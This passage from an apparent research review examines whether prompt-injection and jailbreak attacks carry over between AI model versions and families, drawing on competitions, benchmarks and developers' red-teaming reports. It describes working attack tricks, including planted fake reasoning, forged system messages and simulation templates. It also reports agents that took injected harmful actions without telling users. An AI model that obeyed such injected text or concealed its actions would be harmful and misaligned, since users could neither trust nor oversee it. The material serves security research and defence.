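| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Same model | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 21.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 0.5 points |
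| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

The fun-tuning column alone may overstate how persistent Gemini's weaknesses are. Strings made on one version succeeded at least 56% of the time on every other version, including a version two generations later. But the original injections, which nobody had fitted to any Gemini model, already worked 30% to 48% of the time on those versions. Adding tokens from the random search raised their success rate to between 45% and 86%.

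Fitting the tokens to a particular Gemini version added about 21 points on that version but only 0.5 to 11 points on different versions. The gain stayed above 20 points on two other listings of Gemini 1.0 Pro in Google's service, which were probably the same model or nearly so.

The reason the random search worked so well is less clear. Labunets and colleagues kept the best result from many iterations, so even random tokens had many chances to help. For 15 of the 40 examples, they also began both searches with a short phrase, absent from the original injections, that told the model to follow a new instruction. Some of the apparent success of random tokens may come from this phrase, which uses ordinary words and would probably work on many developers' models.

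With only 40 examples and standard deviations of up to about seven points, the results don't support a difference between moving attacks forward to a newer model and backward to an older one. Strings from Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 72% of the time on the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 56% in the opposite direction, but Gemini 1.0 Pro was also more vulnerable to the original injections and to random search. The gain over random search was larger going forward, at 11 points against 0.5. When Labunets and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the models' replies, the gain was larger going backward, at 7.5 points against 2.5.

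Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest success rates of any target, even though it was the newest model. Labunets and colleagues suggest that it may have become better at following instructions, including injected ones. For a customer who upgraded from Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate of the same fun-tuned strings would have risen from 65% to 89%. This is a serious practical problem, but it isn't evidence of a specific inherited weakness, because random search did almost as well on the new model.

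Results by type of attack suggest that a newer model can share some of its predecessor's strengths and lose some of its weaknesses. Labunets and colleagues developed attacks separately on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash. Password phishing attacks succeeded on only about 20% of examples on 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash. Malicious comments in program code succeeded 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro but only 40% of the time on 1.5 Flash. The newer model was better at analyzing code, which may have helped it detect that the comments were false.

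All of the transfer targets were Gemini models. Labunets and colleagues used an open-weight Gemma model for a side experiment on how many replacement tokens to try, but they didn't test the Gemini attack strings on it or on any other developer's model. It is therefore unknown how much better, if at all, the strings transfer within the Gemini family than outside it. Strings that worked on 89% of attempts against Gemini 2.0 Flash might also have worked on a similarly weak model from another company.

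### Moving a strategy instead of a string

An attacker can also reuse the idea behind an attack but write new text for each target. This is closer to what a skilled person would do when an old string stops working, and it tests whether models share a weakness to a class of attack. However, transfer becomes harder to measure. If the attacker can see the new model's replies and try again, a success may come from what the attacker learned on the old model or on the new one.

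The attack strategies that work can change as models become more robust. Hofer and colleagues found that a generic message claiming special authority often succeeded at the first attempt on Qwen3-4B. Such messages mostly failed against GPT-5. The injections that succeeded against it looked like ordinary content in the document, or presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task.

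Wang and colleagues built PIMiner, a system that collects attack strategies in a library of text files. A language model writes an injection and revises it up to ten times based on what the target does. After each batch of tasks, a second model sorts the successful injections by the trick they used, adds each one to an existing file or starts a new file, and records where the trick failed. For each new task, a third model chooses up to three files for the attacker to use.

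They built the library by attacking GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then stopped updating it. They tested it on 30 tasks from AgentDojo and 21 from IPI Arena, a benchmark from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. An attack counted as a success if at least one of ten tries worked.

| Target | Relation to the models behind the library | IPI Arena | AgentDojo |
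|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Successor to GPT-5 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Larger sibling of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unrelated | 76.2% | 86.7% |

GPT-5.1 is a true successor to GPT-5, and attack strategies learned partly on GPT-5 often succeeded against it. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a relative among the training models, but it was beaten on only one task in each benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no relatives among them and was the easiest of the three to attack. Differences in general robustness explain this pattern much better than family does.

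These differences could still be hiding a family effect. Researchers could test for one by building a second library without using any OpenAI models and checking whether it did worse against GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues tested how much their system's memory helped, but not by model family. Together, the library and the notes from earlier tasks raised the success rate on four unfamiliar targets by an average of 19.8% with one attacker model and 17.8% with another. The attacker used for comparison had neither, but it still had ten tries and could learn from its failures.

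PIMiner found seven strategies, and two of them supplied about 80% of the successful examples in its library. The most common strategy, with 50 examples, invents a procedure in which the malicious action is a required step. Hofer and colleagues found much the same trick against GPT-5, yet 23 of the 50 examples come from attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, so models from different developers share this weakness.

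Other strategies were concentrated in one model rather than spread across its family. Posing as someone the agent already trusted produced eight examples, all from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none from its sibling Haiku. Of the 29 examples that forged the markers of a user's message, 18 came from GPT-5-nano. These counts are a rough guide at best, because they are small and PIMiner's search favors strategies that have worked before.

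In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) stored the attack strategy in a model's weights instead of a library. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to jailbreak a target in conversations of up to five turns. Their method, TRACE, estimates how much a turn contributed to a successful attack by removing it and checking whether the target still gives a harmful answer. The trained attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, so it can adapt to a new target.

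After training against Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker succeeded on 87.8% of 159 harmful requests to that model and 64.2% of the same requests to the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Its success rate on two unrelated models was lower, at 43.2% for gpt-oss-20b and 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap of 19 to 21 points between Qwen2.5-72B and the unrelated models may be evidence that the Qwen models share a weakness.

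But the unrelated models were harder to attack from the start. Before training, the attacker succeeded 44.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and about 23% on each of the two unrelated models. Training roughly doubled its success rate on all three, but its odds of success rose about ninefold on Qwen2.5-7B, the model it had trained against, and less than threefold on the others. He and colleagues give no result for the untrained attacker on Qwen2.5-72B, so it is unclear whether training helped more on this related model than on the unrelated ones.

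Attackers trained on other families did just as well against Qwen. One trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded 85.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, and one trained against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 89.3% of the time, slightly more than the attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B itself. An attacker trained against Google's Gemma 3 27B succeeded 68.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker trained against both gpt-oss and Llama, two well-defended models from outside Google, did better, with success rates of 79.7% and 77.8%.

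The gap between families also depends on how He and colleagues trained the attacker. When training against a single target, they usually penalize the attacker each time the target refuses, which teaches it that model's limits. Removing the penalty raised the Qwen-trained attacker's success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 41.4% to 66.2%, slightly above the penalized attacker's 64.2% on Qwen2.5-72B. For prompt injection, Wang and colleagues similarly note that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly on new targets, although GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained against a varied set of defenders, generalizes better.

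TRACE also studies jailbreaks, mostly across size tiers, so it isn't direct evidence about injections that survive an update. *REPRO* (2026), which describes another automated jailbreaking system, covers successive versions and reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change. This observation is informal, and the paper gives no transfer rates or comparison with other developers' models. Because the attacks needed some adaptation, the result suggests a shared weakness to classes of attack more than to exact strings.

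*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a project that collected prompt injection attacks on an email assistant, includes a recent test of new attacks based on known techniques. Its researchers sorted the collected attacks into types and had GPT-5.4 write 500 new ones from the resulting list, without feedback from the target models. Of these, 90 (18%) triggered an unauthorized tool call by GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) did so with GPT-5.2. The newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, did worse, probably because it is also smaller. The attacks may also have worked especially well on GPT-5.4-mini because a closely related model wrote them, but the test included no attacks by an unrelated model for comparison.

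## Public attack competitions and their transfer matrices

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large public competitions in which participants attacked models from many developers for prize money. Unlike most of the controlled experiments, the competitions tested several model families, including some successive versions, in the same scenarios. The drawback is that participants chose which attacks to try and which models to target.

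### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

The earlier competition ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it, and the prize pool was $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 attempts, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded.

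The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a goal that would break the agent's rules. In one, a calendar assistant looks up local events for a user, and the participant writes the description of one event to try to make the assistant delete everything in the user's calendar for 2025. In another, the participant talks directly to a pharmaceutical sales agent and tries to get it to sell insulin at ten times the legal price. Indirect attacks, like the first, succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions on average, and direct attacks, like the second, in 5.7%.

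After the competition, the organizers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of scenario and model, which produced a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. They also tested attacks made for one model on the others and arranged the results in a transfer matrix. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models.

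The organizers cite high transfer rates between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, as evidence that the models in each pair share weaknesses. But they also name 3.7 Sonnet as a source of attacks that worked on many models, so its attacks would probably work well against 3.5 Sonnet even if the two shared no special weakness. They report no comparison with an unrelated model of similar robustness for either pair.

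Other OpenAI models fit the claim less well. Attacks on o3 transferred widely, while o3-mini was among the most vulnerable targets. o3-mini and its successor, o4-mini, differed substantially in robustness despite having similar capabilities. These cases don't refute the claim, since two models can differ in overall robustness and still share particular weaknesses, but they show that not every pair from one developer behaves like the named pairs.

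The way the organizers reran the attacks may also have made them transfer more easily between related models. When an attack had taken several messages, the organizers kept the earlier conversation, including the original model's replies, and had the new model write only the final response. A newer Claude model would then continue a conversation in which an older Claude model, writing in a similar style, had already started to comply. It is unknown whether this makes a model more likely to comply.

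Two other features could raise transfer rates for all models. The organizers added o3 late, when participants already had weeks of practice, so the attacks that beat it may have been unusually polished. Some attacks also fooled the judges instead of the agents. One agent's rules forbade it to speak French, and a participant passed the judge by having it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Almost any model would do this, so the attack would transfer well without exposing a weakness. The stricter judge should have removed many such cases from the benchmark.

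One result is more suggestive of a family effect. A participant wrote a single-message template with a slot for any harmful request. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 33% on Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. General robustness doesn't easily explain the gap, because Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models most vulnerable to transferred attacks. Two of the Gemini models, 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, are successive versions.

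However, the organizers chose this template as an example of a very successful attack, and they give its results for only these five models. The gap could be a family effect if the template's creator developed it on a Gemini model, or partly luck if the creator tried it on many models and it happened to work best on Gemini. The smallest difference between a Gemini model and an unrelated one, 12 percentage points, is about five scenarios out of 44. The template could also deliver a request for help with a scam, so part of its success is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection.

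### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan published the results of the later competition in March 2026. The three-week competition had 464 participants, 13 models, and a $40,000 prize pool. All 41 scenarios involved indirect injection, so the results are more relevant to cases like Dana's mailbox. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

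Dziemian and colleagues counted most attacks as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates therefore depend on both whether a model obeys an injection and how it reports its work. When attackers got Claude Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action, its reply gave no sign of it 23.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models from one family that tend to tell users about suspicious text would have similar results in this competition even if different injections worked on them.

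Over the whole competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. Attackers beat it at least once in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, but beat Opus 4.5 in only 13. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) calls model family "far more predictive" of robustness than capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Models in a family that have similar success rates share a weakness only in the loosest sense.

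The transfer test is better evidence. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine per combination of model and scenario, and ran each once on the 13 original models and two additional ones. The table gives the rates they report for attacks from some of the models.

| Model the attacks originally beat | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
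|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun on the same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | Above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The matrix is strongly asymmetric. The few attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped plan the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks tended to transfer from more robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

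The rates for attacks that broke Opus 4.5 are imprecise because there were only 44 of them, so a 44% rate represents about 19 successes. More than half of these attacks failed on the hardest target, so Dziemian's conclusion that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything" is too strong for any single attack. But many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they originally broke, so the highest transfer rate one could realistically expect was well below 100%.

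### A possible family signal in the Claude models

Among attacks that had first succeeded against other models, only those from Sonnet 4.5 succeeded against Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. The rate for the remaining attacks can be roughly estimated from the published figures. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the benchmark, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of these had succeeded against it before, and at least 18 had first succeeded against Sonnet 4.5. That leaves at most 27 successes among the other 2,485 attacks, or about 1%.

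If the two Claude models share particular weaknesses, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 should transfer to Opus 4.5 more often than attacks on equally robust models from other developers. The closest comparisons are GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and attacks on Sonnet 4.5 transferred at a rate at least 7 percentage points higher than attacks on any of them. However, Sonnet 4.5 was one of the most robust models in the competition, and attacks on robust models generally transferred better, so some of the gap would exist without any family effect.

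Haiku 4.5 is a useful check because it belongs to the same family and was almost as robust as Sonnet 4.5. The 143 attacks on Haiku 4.5 succeeded no more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5, although a weakness common to the whole family should have helped them too. However, Haiku 4.5 reasoned before answering in the competition, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had reasoning turned off. An attack suited to a model that reasons at length may work less well on one that answers at once. The three models are also size tiers of a single generation, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about which vulnerabilities survive an update.

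### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

The Arena's clearest comparison of successive versions is between two Google models. The benchmark's attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. As noted earlier, the choice of attacks favors the newer model.

This bias explains only part of the drop. About 1,206 of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 344 of the 2,679 had been selected because they had already beaten it. Even if all 344 worked again, the other 2,335 must have succeeded about 37% of the time, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Including the 344 therefore accounts for at most 8 of the 29 points. Some bias may remain in the other attacks, because participants could adapt them to Gemini 2.5 Pro but not to Gemini 3 Pro.

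The update seems to have blocked many old attacks, but about 430 still worked. Testing whether Gemini 3 Pro inherited weaknesses from its predecessor would require comparing the success rate against it of the 344 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with that of attacks on other models of similar robustness. The overall figure of 16% combines the two groups. If both did equally well against Gemini 3 Pro, the surviving attacks would probably be strong against models in general.

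The 16% is also a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark that uses especially strong attacks and allows repeated attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. For models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, rates were as high as 92%.

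Amazon's models improved as well. Of the Arena's benchmark attacks, 51% succeeded against Nova 1 Premier. Nova 2 Lite was more robust, although its name suggests a smaller tier. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are also successive versions. Attacks on either one succeeded more than 10% of the time on the other, but they also succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5.

### Tricks that work across families

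Comparing only exact attack strings may understate the vulnerabilities that models share, because a participant can often make a failed string work with a few changes. Dziemian and colleagues looked for these near-copies by converting each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then grouped very similar attacks that covered at least three scenarios.

The largest group had 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. All of them described the conversation as a simulation and the attacker's text as its control panel. Another group, with 11 attacks on five models, imitated formal documents that claimed to replace the agent's guidelines. A group of 19 attacks on nine models opened with harmless material, such as a job application, before giving the malicious command.

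The simulation template worked on models from several developers, so the weakness isn't limited to one family. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the template exploits something common in how developers train models to follow instructions. But one participant wrote all 63 attacks, and a different participant wrote each of the next three groups. The number of models in a group therefore depends partly on how many models that person tried. A model missing from the group may have resisted the template, or the participant may never have tried the template on it.

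The Agent Red Teaming challenge had similar results. Variants of one trick, text disguised as a new system message, succeeded on every model and in every scenario. Participants also imitated the model's private reasoning to make it seem that the model had already approved the request, or pretended that a new session had begun with different rules.

Dziemian and colleagues also had a language model label each Arena submission with the strategies it used, and they reduced the labels to 27. Planted reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of attempts. Most other strategies succeeded in 3% to 4% of attempts, while emotional appeals and switching languages stayed below 2%. Attempts used about four strategies on average, so these rates can't isolate the effect of any one strategy.

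Planted reasoning was effective against OpenAI's models, the Claude models and the open-weight models. Forged formatting, which makes the attacker's text appear to come from a different part of the conversation, also ranked high for OpenAI and Claude. The open-weight models, which come from four developers and so are not a family, were more vulnerable to other strategies. Dziemian and colleagues see this difference as a possible sign that each family has its own weak points, but the two actual families, OpenAI's models and Claude, had much the same weaknesses.

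The transfer test did reveal one way families might differ. Attacks with planted reasoning succeeded 27% of the time when rerun across the models, slightly less often than attacks with forged tool calls, formatting or messages, at around 30%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that reasoning formats may differ between models. If so, planted reasoning that imitates one model's format should work better on a successor that uses the same format. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is only about three percentage points and most attacks in the benchmark came from the less robust models.

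### Family resemblance or a general order of robustness

A simple model could explain the results of both competitions. In it, an attack works if its strength exceeds the target's robustness. Any attack that beats the most robust target would then beat all the others, and attacks on weak targets would mostly fail against strong ones. Model families would affect transfer only through their members' robustness.

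Korgul and colleagues test this idea more cleanly with TRAP, their benchmark for web agents. Its 630 injections combine 35 templates with 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. TRAP avoids the main biases of a competition because nobody adapted the injections to a particular model or discarded the ones that failed.

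The average transfer rate from GPT-5, the model with the lowest success rate, was 82.5%, compared with about 28% if successes on different models had been independent. Of the injections that beat DeepSeek-R1, 26.0% also beat GPT-5. The highest possible rate was 29.3%, because 273 injections beat DeepSeek-R1 and only 80 beat GPT-5. The successes on GPT-5 were nearly a subset of those on DeepSeek-R1, as the simple model predicts.

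These figures also show that asymmetry alone is weak evidence about how models fail. When two models face the same attacks, any difference in their attack success rates makes the matrix asymmetric, unless no attack works on both. The large overlap, by contrast, needs an explanation.

TRAP also includes two models from one developer, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b. The next table shows GPT-5's overlap with each of the other models, using counts calculated from the published rates.

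| Target | Injections that succeed | Shared with GPT-5 | Chance overlap | Transfer rate from GPT-5 | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 16 | 90.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 13 | 73.8% | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 171 | 65 | 22 | 81.2% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 24 | 78.8% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 35 | 88.8% | 0.35 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best unrelated model to compare with gpt-oss-120b, because they have similar success rates. The within-family excess is 2.4 percentage points, or two injections. GPT-5 had considerably more in common with Claude Sonnet 3.7 than with gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5 and Claude were both especially vulnerable to planted reasoning and to long runs of examples, while gpt-oss-120b was more vulnerable to fixed text added at the end.

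This is evidence against a strong developer effect, but it covers only one pair of models, and gpt-oss-120b is much less closely related to GPT-5 than GPT-5.1 would be. Korgul and colleagues also ran the full set of injections only once, so a difference of a few injections could be noise.

A low attack success rate may have little to do with security. Fewer injections succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick than against Claude, but Llama also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, compared with Claude's 83%. Many attacks may have failed because the agent never got far enough to click anything. A ranking by attack success therefore reflects both resistance to injection and inability to complete tasks, especially among weaker models.

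### When successful attacks fail to transfer

Ranking models by robustness doesn't explain everything. In *LLMail-Inject*, participants attacked an email assistant protected by various defenses, and the organizers ran the same defended setups with two models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a paper about a defense against injections, uses the released data to calculate how often attacks worked on both models when one team had sent an identical subject line and message to each.

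Attacks succeeded against at least one model in 285 such pairs of submissions, and against both models in only 22 of those pairs (7.7%). If every success on either model counts as a possible source, 44 of the 307 successes had a matching success on the other model. That transfer rate of 14.3% is far below the 44–81% for attacks from Opus 4.5.

The two figures come from different tests. The email attacks had to get past a particular defense and produce an exact tool call, and each team decided which messages to resubmit. The rate also varied between defenses, from 4.5% for one that marks untrusted text to 38.9% for one in which a language model screens the messages. The 14.3% combines both directions of transfer. If one of the models was much more robust, most of the few attacks that succeeded against it might have transferred to the other, even though the combined rate was low.

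Russinovich also replayed successful attacks from the email competition on two newer models from different developers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. In one set of 1,537 replays, 105 succeeded on gpt-oss-20b and 117 on Qwen3-30B. If the successes were independent, about 8 would have succeeded on both models, but 62 did. The phi correlation is about 0.53, roughly the same as in the earlier invented example of two versions of one model. A tester who found this overlap between two related models, and had no unrelated model for comparison, could easily mistake it for inheritance.

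Most of this overlap comes from one class of attack. Fake conversation turns and forged tool calls made up at least 90% of the successes on each model. Attacks that used encodings or other disguises to evade a detector succeeded only around 0.4% of the time. How well an attack works therefore depends on what it was made to overcome. A disguise that gets past one company's filter is useless against a model that has no such filter, while a forged user message may work on models from many developers.

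The order-of-robustness model needs at least this refinement, because attacks differ in kind as well as in strength. With it, the model explains most of the transfer in both competitions without a family effect. Only the Gemini template and the success of Sonnet 4.5's attacks on Opus 4.5 fit a family effect better. Each has a plausible alternative explanation, and neither gives a reliable estimate of how large the effect might be.

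### Later rounds

Gray Swan intended to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models, which would have allowed researchers to follow model families over time. As of August 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed no results from any round after the one reported in March. By then the company had given developers the attacks on their own models, so developers may have trained new versions on them.

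A newer benchmark covers later models. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, and that it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced the benchmark from the Agent Red Teaming challenge, on which the Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes results for several model families in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

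Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against its successor, Opus 5, in 2.0%. The success rate hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (20.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%), the most capable GPT-5.6 model. It varied far more within the GPT-5.6 generation, reaching 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

These rates are for the same set of attacks, so they are easier to compare than results from separate competitions. But the benchmark is poorly suited to finding weaknesses specific to one family, because its creators favored attacks that work on many models. An attack that beat every GPT model and no others would have been less likely to be included, although it would be the best evidence of a weakness that OpenAI's models share.

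## Developers' own records from one release to the next

Competition organizers can test only the models available at the time. A developer keeps every version it has made, so it can run one set of attacks on all of them with the same harness and the same test of success. It can use replays or adaptive attacks. A replay runs old attacks unchanged on a new model and measures how many still work. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops the attack against the model under test, which can also reveal old tricks that work when reworded. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published results of both kinds, and new versions tend to look much safer in replays than under adaptive attacks.

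### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on what it found, and then attacked the new version. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated conversations in which a user has mentioned a private detail, such as a passport number, and later asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker controls the email or invitation, and succeeds if the model passes on the private detail through a tool call. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many different conversations. The success rate is the share of unseen conversations in which the best text worked.

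Shi and colleagues generated these texts with three methods. The first was a version of TAP that scored each reply by how closely it matched the desired tool call. In the second, the actor-critic method, one model wrote an injection and another suggested improvements, guided by the probability that the target would make the call. The third, beam search, added random tokens to a plain request and kept those that raised this probability, which produced gibberish much like GCG's.

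To train Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection, Google DeepMind used successful attacks as patterns for thousands more, and paired each with a reply that did what the user asked and ignored the attacker. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests measure whether resistance carried over to a tool that was not in those examples.

The replay suggested that the training had worked very well. Across 1,799 prompts, attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved five tools absent from the training. The training appeared less effective when the three methods were run against Gemini 2.5 itself.

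| Method | Attacker's text is in | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Gibberish attacks almost stopped working on Gemini 2.5, but TAP's readable text still worked in nearly every calendar conversation. TAP found that text with 2,160 queries, half the 4,320 it took on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had only replayed earlier attacks.

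A high adaptive rate doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 inherited a weakness, because TAP may have found a trick that works only on the newer model, and the results aren't broken down by trick. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability limited the gains against readable attacks, because a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack. The roughly 320 replayed prompts that still worked are firmer evidence that some weaknesses carried over. However, they could simply be attacks strong enough to work on unrelated models too, and there is no unrelated model for comparison.

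In the calendar test, the text around the attack affected the results far more than the model version did. When Shi and colleagues followed the untrusted text with a warning not to expose private information, TAP's success rate fell to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI has built a much larger system for attacking its old models in order to train new ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns to resist those particular patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They therefore trained an attacker model together with its targets, called defenders, a method known as self-play. Each round has the same steps, shown here with Dana's email assistant in place of OpenAI's own simulated tasks:

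1. The training program picks a task and a defender, for example summarizing Dana's inbox with one of the GPT models.
2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the stranger's email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to send out the date of the picnic.
3. The attacker drafts the email, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It sometimes sees everything the defender did, including how probable each token was.
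4. The attacker submits a final version. The program discards the practice runs and checks that the attack is realistic. If the attacker altered anything it shouldn't control, such as the email tool itself, it gets no reward.
5. The program places the email in the inbox and lets the defender continue from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the date goes out. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes Dana's summary.
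7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker can also write and run code, which lets it test many variants of an email at once. As the defenders learn to resist one trick, the attacker's success rate dips until it finds another. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, the attacker made plain attempts to override the system message early in training and later produced elaborate imitations of the defender's reasoning.

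An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used a varied population of defenders. GPT-Red, the attacker from the largest run, started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier releases. The first of these releases was GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Both accounts place GPT-5.1 before this kind of training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a separate attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that was looking for weaknesses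 in the company's browser agent by December 2025.

GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside the simulations. Andon Labs had installed an AI agent in OpenAI's office to run a vending machine, and GPT-Red practiced on a simulated copy of it. GPT-Red then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

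### A weakness that lasted until OpenAI trained against it

Attacks by an early version of GPT-Red showed that GPT-5.1 had almost no defense against fake reasoning, the same trick as the planted reasoning in the Arena. In one GPT-Red attack, a search result contains text that imitates the model's own notes and uses an invented policy to justify the conclusion that the model must run a certain command. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same class of attack.

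According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a benchmark Wallace and colleagues built from such attacks, the share the model resisted rose from 5.2% to 95.9%.

GPT-5.1 already had substantial training in the instruction hierarchy, but that training evidently didn't cover fake reasoning, and the weakness remained until OpenAI trained on attacks of this class. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that training on these attacks fixed the weakness. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues supports that explanation. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker, and the ones trained against a self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on direct-injection tests they hadn't trained on.

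The benchmark compares only the two versions, so the weakness may have disappeared in a single release or faded over several. It is a good example of a weakness that persists in a model family, but it isn't unique to OpenAI's models. Wallace and colleagues say that fake reasoning works reliably on a wide range of models, and the Arena results support this.

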